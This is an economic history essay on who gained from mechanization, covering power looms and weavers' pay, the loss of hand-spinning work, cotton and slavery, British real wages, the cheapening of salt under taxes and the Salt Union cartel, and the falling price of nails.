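| What hand weavers earned | Dressing machine | Effective picks per minute needed |
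|---|---|---|
| Their actual pay, 1800–14 | yes | 36–38 |
| A building labourer's wage | yes | about 64 |
| A building labourer's wage | no | about 80 |

The figure in the first row is very close to the 35 picks of Horrocks's real loom, and Allen counts this match as evidence for the model. At 30 picks, the mill would have lost 11 per cent a year. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a loom would have had to be nearly twice as fast to be profitable. Allen dates looms of that speed to 1822, by which time mill owners had been running slower ones for nearly 20 years. He doubts that anyone would have paid for so much improvement without sales, and concludes that the power loom might never have been invented without the golden age.

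The timing partly supports Allen. Horrocks did his main work between 1795 and 1803, when the weaving margin was at its highest in Harley's figures too. But Allen uses average prices for 1800–14, which hide the low margins of 1806–10. A mill owner who bought looms in 1803 would soon have been selling cloth at those margins. Cartwright also spent his fortune before the surge in weavers' pay, so inventors did not need high wages to start looking for a power loom, though they may have needed them to sell one.

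Allen's other evidence comes from Ulster, where linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, although power looms built for cotton needed only small changes to weave linen. Irish weavers cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine killed many people and drove others abroad, wages rose in the 1850s and manufacturers began to install the machines. This is good evidence that wages affect when firms adopt a loom, but weaker evidence that they affect when someone invents it.

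If Allen is right, hand weavers' pay fell partly because it had been high. High pay drew more people into the trade and made even a poor power loom profitable enough to be worth improving. Power looms reached about 100 effective picks a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860, and no hand weaver could compete with that.

### What the mill owners earned

Richard Arkwright and his partner Jedediah Strutt became very rich under Arkwright's patents. By 1787 the patents were gone, and cotton manufacturers were asking the government for help, saying that Indian cloth sold for 20 per cent less than the lowest price they could afford to charge. Manufacturers seeking protection have a reason to exaggerate, so Harley looked for the profits in the accounts of three firms.

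| Firm | Business | Years | Average yearly return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardwell and Birley, with successors | weaving | 1777–1809 | 12.5%, or 11.4% after a salary for each partner |
| Samuel Greg, Quarry Bank Mill | water-frame spinning | 1797–1815 | 18.8%, or 10–13% after a manager's salary and wear on machinery |
| William Gray and Sons | mule spinning | 1801–1810 | a loss, averaging £261 a year |

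The table includes salaries because partners managed their own firms, so part of what the accounts record as profit was pay for that work. The Grays' figure is too low, since it probably leaves out interest the firm paid to family members, but Harley is confident that their return was still poor. At the end of 1808 the firm's debts exceeded its assets.

People who lent money to Cardwell and Birley received 5 per cent a year. The partners earned about twice that, in a business that lost 10 per cent in 1793 and made 45 per cent in 1795. Harley considers the partners' higher return a normal reward for the risk.

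The same accounts suggest that weaving employers shared in the golden age. Cardwell and Birley's yearly returns averaged about 18 per cent for 1791–98, when the weaving margin was high, and about 9 per cent for the firms that continued the business from 1799 to 1810. Some of the earlier profit existed only on paper, because rapid wartime price rises inflated the book value of the firm's stocks of yarn and cloth. Even so, the extra return seems to have disappeared by about the time the margin fell.

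Three firms are a very small sample, and all three did well in the long run. Many others failed, so the industry as a whole probably earned less than these accounts suggest. Samuel Oldknow, who went into spinning in the 1780s, stayed in business only because Arkwright's son supported him. Samuel Crompton never made a fortune from the mule, which he had not patented.

An ordinary rate of profit could still make an owner rich. Cardwell and Birley's capital grew by just over 8 per cent a year, from about £12,000 in 1768 to nearly £140,000 in 1798, mostly because the partners left their earnings in the firm.

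Scholars of the Industrial Revolution disagree about whether such profits were normal or exceptional. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that new factories earned high profits for decades because outsiders could not easily learn the techniques or borrow the money to compete. If so, prices should have fallen slowly. Harley replies that yarn prices were already falling fast in the 1780s and that capital was not so scarce. Greg's mill had £69,047 in the bank in September 1810, two-thirds of everything the firm owned, and could have expanded whenever its owners wished. A new firm without Greg's wealth might have found it harder to expand.

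### The women who had spun by hand

Spinning machines did away with most of the work of making yarn, which women and children had done all over Britain. *'Th'ancient Distaff' and 'Whirling Spindle'* (Muldrew, 2011) estimates that there were more than a million spinners by 1750. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (Schneider) gives a lower figure of about 700,000 around 1770. That is still 8 per cent of the British population, and probably made spinning the largest occupation after farming.

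Spinners earned very little. Muldrew thought they might have made eight pence a day by 1750, and that spinning could bring in over 30 per cent of a poor family's income. Humphries and Schneider used a much larger collection of wage records and found that the great majority earned three or four pence a day. In their data, wages recorded in account books were about a third lower than those reported by travellers and pamphleteers, after adjusting for fibre and the spinner's age and sex. If Muldrew's wage is double the true figure but his estimate of the family's other earnings is right, spinning would have provided closer to a sixth of the family's income.

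These wages matter to historians because Allen explains the mechanization of spinning in the same way as that of weaving. He argues that spinners' wages rose before 1770, which made the first crude jennies and water frames worth using. Humphries and Schneider find no such rise. Allen has objected that they count too many part-time workers and spinners of poor yarn, a criticism they answer in *Losing the Thread*. Either way, spinners had no golden age like the weavers', because the machines replaced their work directly but at first created more work for weavers.

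New jobs in the mills did not make up for the loss. Factory spinning employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, as Schneider notes, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Women had spun at home in almost every part of the country, but the first mills needed fast rivers and the later ones clustered in the factory towns of the north. A labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take a job in Lancashire unless her husband could find one there too, and the early mills had little work for men. Some early mills took on orphans from the workhouses instead.

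Those who did get mill jobs earned more. Humphries and Schneider (2018) estimate in *Stranded spinsters* that factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had typically earned over the century. But mill workers gave up control of their hours, and many worked in unhealthy conditions. A woman spinning at home could stop for the harvest and start again in winter, when farms had no work for her.

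Nobody counted the unemployed at the time, so Schneider drew on more than 200 written sources. Around 1770 the travel writer Arthur Young reported that there was work for women almost everywhere he went, and spinning in more than half the places he described. In the early 1830s a government commission on poor relief sent questions to parishes across England and Wales, and 1,563 replied. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Nineteen per cent said the work was seasonal, and some of these parishes are also counted in the 34 per cent.

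Schneider also compared the places in both Young's books and the later survey. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning around 1770, but none reported any in the 1830s. By then, women had little or only irregular work in half of these places, compared with just one place around 1770.

These sources do not show how many women were left without work, or how much of the shortage was due to spinning machines. Grain farms were also hiring fewer women in those years. But several parishes reported the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and it is hard to see what else could have removed so much winter work from so many villages.

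This left poor families dependent on a man's wage that had not risen to replace the woman's. Humphries and Schneider link this dependence to the rapid growth in spending on poor relief. They also argue that in much of the countryside, the wife's work disappeared before her husband earned enough to support the family. They therefore doubt the usual explanation for the rise of the family with one male earner, that wives chose to stay at home once the family could afford it.

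The government did very little. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780 but took no action. A pamphlet published that year proposed a tax on the machines, perhaps the first such proposal anywhere. More than fifty years later, some parishes were still telling the Poor Law commissioners about the loss of spinning work.

### Cotton growers and the people they enslaved

Cheap yarn increased the demand for raw cotton, and growers' income rose greatly even though the price fell. Harley's price data show that cotton cost about 15 pence a pound in Britain in 1793 and 11.5 pence in 1820. At those prices, and using Munro's export quantities, the American South's cotton exports were worth about £31,000 in 1793 and £5.75 million in 1820. Merchants and shipowners took some of this money, but most of the growth must have gone to the South. By 1860 the region was growing two-thirds of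 the world's cotton, according to the University of Central Florida's *Cotton is King*.

Growing more cotton took land and labour, and in the American South enslaved people did much of the work. In 1808 the United States banned the import of enslaved people from Africa. Planters who wanted more enslaved workers then had to buy them from other American owners, and prices rose sharply, according to a history from Bay Path University.

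The price of an enslaved person depended on the income a planter expected from that person's labour, minus the cost of keeping them alive. As cotton made this labour more valuable, it raised prices and enriched people who already owned slaves, including many who grew no cotton. Slaveholders sold more than one million people within the United States between 1820 and 1860, most of them from states such as Virginia and Maryland to planters in Mississippi, Alabama and Louisiana.

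The enslaved workers received none of this money. One owner paid it to another, and the owners also kept what the cotton earned. Higher prices increased the risk that an owner would send enslaved people hundreds of miles away from their husbands, wives or children. Their labour was a scarce complement to the spinning machine and its value rose, but the income went to whoever had the legal right to collect it.

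The effect on the price of land is less clear. Demand for cotton gave new value to soil that could grow it, but the supply of such soil grew quickly as settlers and planters moved west. The American Yawp's *The Cotton Revolution* records that land in the fertile Mississippi Delta sold for as little as 40 cents an acre in the 1830s. The economic historian Joseph Francis notes that farms in the South as a whole were worth little per acre before the Civil War, which other historians have cited as evidence that slavery held back the region's economy. These averages include much uncleared land, so they don't rule out large gains for the owners of good cotton fields. But they suggest that workers were scarcer than land, and that more of the new income came from owning people than from owning land.

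Slavery could be profitable for slaveholders without being necessary for cheap cotton. In 1918 the historian U. B. Phillips argued from the prices of cotton and of enslaved people that slavery had become unprofitable before the Civil War. Later economists argued that slave labour was profitable and efficient (Econlib). Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, doubts its wider benefits. The slave states discouraged immigrants, built too few roads and railways, and left most of their people without schooling. Wright thinks that free family farmers might have grown just as much cotton on the same land. If so, British mills and their customers would have had cheap cotton anyway, and slavery changed who received the income from growing it.

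### British wages and buyers abroad

Most British workers neither spun nor wove cotton. They gained from the machines if their wages bought more, and by most estimates wages bought only a little more for a long time. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12 per cent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

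During the pause, Allen finds, workers' share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half, while the profit share doubled from 20 per cent to over 40. The return on capital across the economy rose from nearly 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to 15 per cent in the early nineteenth and over 20 per cent by mid-century. The cotton firms in Harley's accounts were therefore earning no more than capital earned elsewhere. Allen's explanation is that the new techniques needed a lot of capital, which had to come mainly from the savings of people who already received profits or rents. Capital was the scarce complement to the new techniques, so its owners gained until they had saved and invested enough to make it less scarce.

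In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Nicholas Crafts used newer estimates of national income for the same years and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by only 16 per cent and real earnings by 12 per cent. In his view, wages grew slowly mainly because the economy did. Population was also growing faster than ever before, and he estimates that population growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

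Crafts also disagrees that workers' share of national income fell. In his figures it rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, but at the expense of landowners.

The two historians use the same money wages, and differ mainly in how they correct them for inflation. Allen divides wages by the cost of what workers bought, which included a great deal of food. This is the right measure for how well people lived. To find workers' share of income, Crafts divides wages by the price of everything Britain produced, because

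workers' share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Cheaper cloth can greatly raise a mill worker's wage relative to the price of what she makes while barely changing her living standard. Suppose she spends most of her wage on bread and the mill sells most of its cloth abroad. If the price of cloth halves while her wage and the price of bread stay the same, her wage buys hardly any more than before, but her employer must sell twice as many yards of cloth to cover it.

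This means Crafts can be right about shares and Allen right that most workers saw little improvement. The size of that improvement is still disputed. Crafts mentions two other recent estimates in which real earnings rose by 35 and 47 per cent between 1780 and 1840, although he sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind them. Wages also differed widely between trades, which an average does not show. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, describes flat average wages and growing inequality between workers from 1770 to 1840, and the building labourers and weavers of Lancashire are an example. The averages cover the whole economy, in which cotton was one industry among many, so they cannot show what cheap cloth alone did to wages.

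Much of the saving from machine production went to customers overseas, who got more cloth for every pound of sugar, tea or raw cotton they sent in return. Between 1801 and 1840, according to figures Crafts quotes, the quantity of foreign goods Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44 per cent. British exports became cheaper largely because machines were making them, cotton goods above all.

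## How did salt become cheap, and what was built on it?

Spinning machines made yarn cheap by saving labour. Making salt took less labour but a lot of fuel in damp countries, where people boiled water away to get it. In several countries, a tax also added far more to the price than production did. Salt became cheap partly through better methods and partly through changes in the law. Later, one British company tried to raise the price again.

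### Why people paid so much for salt

According to Calvert's *Salt and the Salt Industry*, an adult needs only a quarter to half an ounce of salt a day, which comes to between 6 and 11 pounds a year. People wanted much more than that because salt kept meat, fish and butter from rotting. The historian Anton Howes compares salt to refrigeration in an interview with the economist Shruti Rajagopalan (*Anton Howes on Trade, Innovation, and the Forgotten History of Salt*).

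The sea holds more salt than anyone could use, but evaporating the water takes strong sun or a lot of fuel. Salt is also worth little for its weight, so it was expensive to carry inland. Packhorses brought coal to the salt towns of Cheshire in north-west England and took salt to Lancashire and the Potteries.

Some popular stories exaggerate how precious salt was, such as the claim that it was worth its weight in gold. Qalam's *Looking for an Increase in Salary?* quotes Marco Polo's description of a place where people used half-pound cakes of salt as small change, and eighty cakes bought one unit of gold. Even if that unit had weighed a full pound, gold would have been worth 40 times its weight in salt.

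Another story, that Roman soldiers were paid in salt, has no evidence behind it, according to Kiwi Hellenist (2017), a classicist's blog. The English word "salary" comes from the Latin *salarium*, which seems to be related to the word for salt, but the blog notes that no ancient writer explains the connection. Historians reconstruct soldiers' pay from recorded sums of money, as in *Roman army pay scales revisited*. Payments in kind became substantial in the fourth century, but this does not show that soldiers were paid in salt.

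### From sunshine to vacuum pans

Sea water is about 2.5 per cent salt, while saturated brine, which can dissolve no more, is about 26 per cent. To make a ton of salt, a maker must therefore evaporate 39 tons of water from sea water but less than three tons from saturated brine. Boiling brine from a good inland spring took less than a tenth of the fuel needed to boil sea water.

In dry, sunny places salt makers needed no fuel. They let sea water or brine into shallow ponds, where the sun evaporated the water. This took a lot of land. The solar works at Syracuse in New York State, which used brine from springs, covered about 275 acres and made some 87,500 tons a season. French makers on the Bay of Biscay produced a grey, impure solar salt, which English refiners dissolved in sea water and boiled to make it white.

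Cheshire had brine springs but little sun, so its salt makers boiled the brine in open pans. As the water evaporated, salt crystals sank to the bottom, and workers raked them out. They used lead pans and wood fires until about the 1620s, when wood became too expensive. Coal was cheaper but often melted the lead, according to *Early Modern Period* by the Salt Association, the trade body for British salt makers. Makers switched to iron pans, which cost more and rusted but could be much larger.

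The towns had also limited output with rules on pan size and on when people could boil brine. In 1695 Samuel Acton dug his own pit at Nantwich and made salt continuously. The town took him to court, lost on appeal and went bankrupt paying his costs. Elsewhere in Cheshire the rules had already broken down.

In 1670 John Jackson was looking for coal near Northwich when he found rock salt. Miners dug it out, leaving pillars of salt to hold up the roof. The rock salt was brown, so refiners dissolved it and boiled the brine to get white salt. Merchants at Liverpool dissolved the rock salt in sea water, and the salt already in the water saved them about a tenth of the cost.

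Pumping brine eventually replaced most of this mining. Water in a salt bed dissolves about a quarter of its own weight in salt, and a pump can lift the brine to the surface without miners. From the mid-nineteenth century, many of the Cheshire mines collapsed and flooded, and salt makers pumped brine out of them. On the Tees in north-east England, where the salt was about ten times as deep, firms sank shafts and let in water on purpose, according to an 1889 newspaper report in Papers Past.

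The ground above the dissolving salt sank. By one estimate, water covered 2,700 acres around Northwich and Winsford by 1880, and in Northwich alone the sinking had damaged nearly 400 houses and other buildings. Salt makers did not have to compensate the owners, which helped make salt cheaper for buyers. An Act of 1891 allowed a compensation levy of up to threepence per 1,000 gallons of brine, or between two and three pence per ton of salt.

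Open pans still wasted fuel. By Calvert's account, they never made more than about two tons of salt from a ton of coal. The vacuum pan, which came to Britain from the United States around 1900, made about six. Brine boils at 226°F in an open pan but at only about 100°F in a strong vacuum. A plant with three closed pans uses the same heat three times. Steam from an engine boils the brine in the first pan, steam from that brine boils the second, and steam from the second boils the third.

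British makers had resisted earlier inventions of this kind. Thomas Ward, an expert at the Salt Union, Britain's largest salt company, argued in 1894 that salt was too cheap to justify elaborate machinery. A vacuum plant cost between £26,000 and £100,000. With coal at five shillings a ton, it would have saved about 1s 8d of coal per ton of salt. Salt often sold for five or six shillings a ton at the works, so this was a large saving, but only if the plant ran near full capacity and the extra skilled labour did not cost too much. Calvert thinks large profits from the old process made the makers too comfortable to change. But he also describes years in which they sold salt below cost, so high profits cannot be the whole explanation.

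### How governments kept salt expensive

In 1693 the English government began to tax salt at the works. The Salt Association's *Salt & the Salt Tax. Eighteenth Century Salt Making* puts the tax on English white salt at several times its market value. The wars with France then made it much heavier. The duty was 10 shillings a bushel by 1801, and Parliament raised it to 15 in 1805, according to Fells's *The British Salt Trade in the Nineteenth Century* (1901). A bushel weighed 56 pounds, so the duty came to £30 a ton. That was about 40 times the price of salt in 1839, after the tax had gone, when a ton cost 14 to 16 shillings.

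Exporters could claim the £30 back, and some fraudulently claimed it on the weight of water the salt had absorbed on the boat to Liverpool.

Members of Parliament disagreed about how much the duty cost the poor. In a February 1822 debate recorded in Hansard, John Calcraft said that it took 20 to 25 shillings a year from a labourer. The Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that the tax raised £1.5 million from a population of 14 to 15 million, or about two shillings a head. At that rate, a family of five would have paid ten shillings, half of Calcraft's lower figure. The Chancellor's figure is more reliable for what the government received, but families paid more than that because each dealer added a profit to the taxed price. Labourers bought about as much salt as rich people did, so the tax took a larger share of labourers' income.

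The tax also raised the cost of anything made with salt. Calcraft said that Britain had lost nearly all its trade in salting beef and pork to countries with cheaper salt. Ireland could import English rock salt duty-free for most of the eighteenth century, and it developed a large refining industry. The Salt Association links this untaxed salt to the growth of Ireland's industries in salted meat, fish and butter, of which Ireland became the world's largest exporter. The butter trade also depended on Ireland's good pasture.

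Parliament cut the duty to two shillings in 1823 and abolished it in 1825. Rough estimates suggest that people used much more salt as it became cheaper. At 15 shillings a bushel, the duty was 3.2 pence a pound, so the Chancellor's figure of two shillings a head implies that the average person bought seven or eight pounds of fully taxed salt a year. One member in the same debate said the poor paid 18 shillings a bushel, or nearly four pence a pound. By 1888, refined salt sold in shops for a halfpenny a pound, and people used about 40 pounds each at home, according to Macrosty's *The Trust Movement in British Industry*.

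| | About 1822 | 1888 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price per pound | 3.9 pence | 0.5 pence |
| Pounds bought per person per year | 7.5 | 40 |
| Spending per person per year | 29 pence | 20 pence |

The price fell by 87 per cent and purchases rose about fivefold, so spending per person fell by about a third. The real increase in use was smaller, because the 1822 figure leaves out smuggled salt and salt for the fisheries, which was taxed at a lower rate. People also became richer over those 66 years, so salt's share of their spending fell by more than a third. As with Marshall's tea drinker, what people spent on salt is a poor measure of how much it benefited them.

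Some people expected a much faster response. In 1819 a member of Parliament predicted that with a duty of about £5 a ton, farmers alone would use 200,000 to 300,000 tons a year on their land and animals (Hansard). Farmers used far less than that in the first decade after repeal. In the early 1830s the River Weaver, the main route out of Cheshire, carried about 369,000 tons of white salt a year for all uses, and Britain exported about 300,000 tons of salt in 1833.

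France had been notorious for its own salt tax, the *gabelle*. Edmund Burke boasted in 1769 that the English paid two pence a pound for salt while the French paid five. At 18 shillings a bushel, the English of 1822 paid slightly less than the French had in 1769, though Calcraft claimed they paid much more. The Chancellor thought the worst part of the *gabelle* was how officials collected it. The French government made people buy salt at particular places and banned trade in it between districts.

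In Bengal, the East India Company made salt scarce by keeping cheaper salt out. The coast is a bad place to make salt because rivers dilute the sea and the air is humid. Traders had once brought salt down the rivers from Sambhar Lake in dry north-western India. After taking over Bengal in the 1760s, the Company set up a monopoly and restricted imports to protect its revenue, which kept local production going. Workers in the coastal jungle dug up salty sand, washed out the salt and boiled the brine over wood fires. Howes recalls estimating that about 6 per cent of them died each year, many killed by tigers, although some officials suspected that some of the missing workers had run away.

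The British built a customs line across India to stop smugglers, and for long stretches it was a thick, thorny hedge. They abandoned it in 1878, while they were replacing separate regional systems with a single customs zone. Railways then brought Sambhar salt to Bengal again.

Estimates of the price of salt in Bengal vary widely. An article from Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, on Dickens Journals Online, said that Indians paid eight pence a pound, while English shops sold three pounds for a penny. Eight pence is hard to believe, because the Kipling Society's *Salt and the Indian Salt Tax* gives a wholesale price of five rupees for 82 pounds in 1836. At about two shillings to the rupee, that is 1.5 pence a pound, which is still more than four times what English shoppers paid.

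### The Salt Union tries to raise the price

British salt makers did very well in the early 1870s, when the Franco-Prussian War cut production on the Continent, and they built more works. The number of pans rose from 752 in 1867 to 1,311 in 1876, and the new ones were larger. Demand did not keep up, and the price of common salt, the standard grade, fell from 14s 8d a ton at the works in 1873 to 4s 9d in 1881.

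Makers repeatedly agreed to keep prices up, but anyone with idle pans could make money by breaking the agreement. In October 1888, 64 firms instead sold their works to a single new company, the Salt Union. Its directors expected to make two million tons a year, about nine-tenths of the country's output, and to earn an extra five shillings on each ton. The increase would have cost the average person only a penny a year for salt used at home.

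At first the plan worked. The average prices in the next table are the value of British salt exports divided by their weight, both taken from Fells. The dividends, from Macrosty, are the yearly payments on the company's ordinary shares, as a percentage of their face value.

| Year | Exports (tons) | Average price per ton | Value of exports | Salt Union dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 898,671 | 10s 10d | £485,915 | none yet |
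| 1889 | 666,757 | 16s 2d | £538,513 | 10% |
| 1890 | 726,021 | 17s 11d | £652,671 | 7% |
| 1891 | 671,265 | 17s 9d | £596,408 | 5% |
| 1893 | 636,135 | 15s 10d | £504,500 | 3% |
| 1896 | 660,935 | 14s 3d | £470,330 | 1% |
| 1898 | 689,178 | 13s 4d | £460,319 | none |

Between 1888 and 1890 the export price rose by two-thirds, while the quantity exported fell by only a fifth, so exporters took in a third more money. Foreign buyers could not quickly find other salt or do without it.

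Other producers soon began competing with the Salt Union. In *Industrial and Commercial History*, the economist Thorold Rogers predicted that higher prices would bring untouched deposits in Durham into use, since boring a deep well cost only a quarter of what it had 20 or 30 years before. New works opened in Durham and several other places, including Cheshire, where the two main beds held an estimated 2.8 billion tons. Chemical manufacturers at Widnes bought salt fields at Fleetwood to supply themselves. German statisticians named the Salt Union as one of the chief reasons their country's rock salt exports had grown.

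In August 1891, after a dispute on the board, the chairman announced that the company would review its prices and lower them where necessary. Doing this was difficult because many of the former owners had kept the right to distribute the Union's salt. Sales fell from the two million tons given in the prospectus to 853,000 tons in 1900. By 1898 the country's salt exports were earning less than before the merger.

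Besides new competitors, several other changes hurt the Union. Coal became more expensive, and Macrosty puts coal at 80 per cent of the cost of salt, though Fells puts it at no more than half. The United States taxed imported salt for most of the decade. Sailing ships had often carried salt cheaply, or even free, as ballast on the way out, but the steamships that replaced them could use water instead. The largest industrial customers were also beginning to use brine instead of salt. The Union could have survived some of these losses by lowering its prices, but it had promised its investors a return on £4 million.

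Much of the expected profit had gone to the firms that sold their works. Calvert describes one property for which the Union paid £600,000, although its own representative had valued it at £400,000. The company's workers also gained. Their association had been mainly a friendly society, which helped members in hard times, but after the merger it became an effective trade union and won large pay rises. Investors did worst. A £10 ordinary share was worth about £1 12s at the end of 1899, and the company paid only one ordinary dividend from 1897 to 1914, of 0.5 per cent.

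The industry's repeated agreements to control prices kept collapsing. One broke up shortly before May 1913, after which prices and the Union's profit fell again, according to Dominion (1913), a New Zealand newspaper. The company eventually recovered, paying dividends of 12.5 per cent for 1927, according to The Spectator (1928), and 9 per cent for 1932, according to The Spectator's *Salt Union* (1933). These percentages are higher than they would have been on the original shares, because the company had cut the face value of each ordinary share from £10 to £4 in 1902.

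### Soda, bleach and caustic soda

Soap, glass and textile makers needed soda, which they had got from plant ash. The French chemist Nicolas Leblanc found a way to make it from salt. Workers heated salt with sulphuric acid to get sodium sulphate, then roasted this with limestone and coal to get soda. Once the salt duty fell, the process became practical in Britain on a large scale. James Muspratt's works opened at Liverpool in 1823, but its fumes were so bad that it soon had to move. The Salt Association's *Salt Making after the Salt Tax* describes how soda works grew on Merseyside, close to the Cheshire salt, while others expanded on Tyneside and in Glasgow. Manufacturers also recovered chlorine from the waste gas and used it to make bleaching powder for cloth and paper.

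In 1873 John Brunner and Ludwig Mond bought a licence for a cheaper process from the Belgian firm Solvay. They passed carbon dioxide through brine mixed with ammonia to produce sodium bicarbonate, then heated that to make soda. The Salt Association's *The Ammonia-Soda Process* explains that using brine directly saved the cost of evaporating it. Salt makers lost business because soda makers could now buy land with brine under it and pump their own. In 1896 British factories used 428,600 tons of salt in brine for this process, and 360,929 tons of dry salt to make soda by the older methods.

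The Leblanc manufacturers could not match the new ammonia process on cost, so in 1890 most of them merged into the United Alkali Company, as *United Alkali Co* in Grace's Guide records. Their remaining advantage was bleaching powder, because the ammonia process wasted the chlorine in the salt. In the late 1890s they began to lose that advantage to electrolysis, which produces chlorine and caustic soda directly by passing an electric current through brine. Electrolysis recovered 90 per cent of the chlorine, compared with 50 per cent in the Leblanc process. So much bleaching powder came onto the market that its export price fell from £7.09 a ton in 1895 to £3.89 in 1903.

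Macrosty's figures from about 1905 show how differently companies fared with the same cheap raw material. Capital includes shares and long-term loans where he gives them.

| Company | Main business | Yearly profit | Capital | Profit as share of capital | Ordinary dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Union | salt | £68,399 | £2.6 million | 3% | none |
| United Alkali | Leblanc soda and bleach | £426,440 | £8.7 million | 5% | none |
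| Castner-Kellner | chlorine and caustic soda by electricity | no figure | £0.7 million | no figure | 4–6% |
| Brunner, Mond | ammonia-process soda | £704,469 | £2.8 million | 25% | 35% |

The percentages are only a rough measure of how well each business ran, because the Salt Union and United Alkali had both overpaid for their works, which makes their profits look small relative to their capital. But Brunner, Mond made ten times as much money as the Salt Union on a similar amount of capital.

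Cheap salt cannot explain that difference, because United Alkali also had it. Brunner, Mond had a cheaper process, and Macrosty also praises its directors' scientific knowledge and business ability. It also faced less competition. According to the Science Museum Group's *Brunner, Mond & Co. Limited*, the company took over other chemical companies in the area or persuaded them to stop making soda. Castner-Kellner's electrical process was even newer, but the company earned only an ordinary return after the price of bleach collapsed.

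At least one firm also made a very good profit from salt itself. Cerebos, which sold branded table salt, made £226,218 in 1930 and paid a dividend of 30 per cent free of tax (The Spectator, *Profits from Salt*, 1931). The Salt Union, which sold mostly in bulk, made £193,803 the following year. The example of one successful company shows that a brand could make salt profitable, but not that it usually did.

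### Salt in the United States in 2025

American producers sold or used about 39 million tonnes of salt in 2025, worth $2.6 billion, according to the US Geological Survey's yearly summary (MacGregor, in *Salt*). The next table gives the average price at the mine or plant, and its last column multiplies each price by the quantity. The results add up to only $2.4 billion, so the shares of value are approximate.

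| Type of salt | Price per tonne | Share of weight | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In brine | $11 | 44% | 8% |
| Rock salt | $54 | 38% | 33% |
| Solar salt | $150 | 9% | 22% |
| Vacuum-pan and open-pan salt | $260 | 9% | 38% |

Salt from a vacuum pan costs about 24 times as much as the same weight of salt in brine. Most of the difference comes from processing, purity and packaging. Salt in brine has not been dried. Rock salt has to be mined and crushed, and may still contain dirt. Vacuum pans produce clean, fine crystals, some of which the producer also presses into pellets or packs in bags.

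The prices do not show which producers make the most profit. A brine producer selling at $11 could make a better return than a company selling vacuum salt at $260, which has to pay for energy, equipment and bags. The Geological Survey does not publish those costs. The prices also leave out transport and shops' margins, which can be much larger than the price at the works. In 1888, British shoppers paid the equivalent of 93s 4d a ton for refined salt, while common salt at the works had averaged about 5s 6d a ton over the previous ten years.

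The chemical industry bought about 42 per cent of American salt in 2025, nearly all of it in brine and mostly to make chlorine and caustic soda. Another 37 per cent went to de-icing roads. Nobody would have spread salt on roads at the British price of 1822, but a lower price made new uses worthwhile, as in Bessen's account of cloth.

The whole American salt industry employed about 4,000 people at its mines and plants, or one for every 10,000 tonnes. In the late 1830s the Cheshire salt trade employed about 8,000, including boatmen. The River Weaver had carried 369,000 tons a year in the early 1830s, which works out to fewer than 50 tons per worker. Part of the gap is due to the different products, since nearly half of American salt stays dissolved in brine, while Cheshire's workers boiled nearly all of theirs.

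Even so, parts of New York State ran short of rock salt in early 2025, when severe weather raised demand and supplies were limited. The United States has vast deposits and also imported 19 million tonnes that year, but not enough salt had reached those parts of the state before the roads froze.

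## Do other mechanised goods follow the same path?

Nails fell in price more slowly than cloth. Sichel (2021) found in *The Price of Nails since 1695* that the real price of nails fell by a factor of about ten between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century, or about 1.5 per cent a year. The price of calico, by Harley's figures, fell by four-fifths in under fifty years.

### Nails

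In the 1700s Americans sometimes burned down abandoned buildings to recover the nails. The builders of the Maryland State Capitol's wooden dome, completed in 1788, used pegs and iron straps instead of nails, presumably because they were scarce and expensive, according to *The Price of Nails since 1700*, an earlier version of Sichel's study.

A blacksmith took about a minute to hammer a nail from an iron rod. In the 1770s and 1780s American inventors began patenting machines that cut nails from thin strips of iron, and a century later manufacturers switched to steel wire. A modern machine makes about 500 nails a minute and one worker can tend seven machines, so a minute of work now produces about 3,500 nails instead of one.

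The price of nails fell only tenfold because shaping them was never most of the cost. Sichel estimates that labour made up about a third of the cost in 1790 and materials slightly more. The cost of iron limited the fall in price, as the cost of raw cotton did for coarse yarn, and rising wages limited it too.

Sichel separated these influences with a standard piece of accounting:

change in price = weighted average of changes in input prices − growth in multifactor productivity

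The weights are each input's share of the cost. Multifactor productivity is the extra output that firms get without using more inputs. In the two periods when nail prices fell fastest, 1821–60 and 1881–1930, multifactor productivity lowered the price by 2.6 and 2.3 percentage points a year. Cheaper iron and steel lowered it by another 0.75 and 1.3 points, and higher wages offset some of the fall.

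Better machines were only part of this productivity growth. Sichel cites research by Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode, who attribute about a third of the rise in American manufacturing productivity between 1813 and 1897 to mechanization itself. Much of the rest came from changes such as dividing the work into more specialized jobs.

In 1810 Americans spent about 0.4 per cent of GDP on nails, slightly more than the share households spent on personal computers in 2019. By 2017 the share spent on nails had fallen by a factor of more than 40, to below 0.01 per cent. The price fell much less, so the quantity of nails must have grown more slowly than the economy.

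Cheap nails did create one very large new use, balloon framing. American builders had traditionally framed houses with posts and beams. In the nineteenth century they began to nail walls together from many light wooden studs. This was considerably cheaper, but it took so many nails that it made sense only once their price had fallen.

The building industry did not take a growing share of spending as a result. Its share of American GDP fell from 16 per cent in 1839 to about 6¾ per cent in 2019. But Potter (2026), in *Where Has Construction Automation Been Successful?*, puts direct labour at close to half the cost of building a new single-family home in the United States, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for manufacturing a car. Building workers are therefore an expensive complement to nails, but they do not necessarily earn a scarcity rent.

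### The price of a nail in the wall

The real price of nails in Sichel's series has risen since the middle of the twentieth century. Steel became more expensive, and measured productivity in nail making fell. Sichel finds the fall in productivity puzzling, and doubts it happened because manufacturers forgot how to organize a factory.

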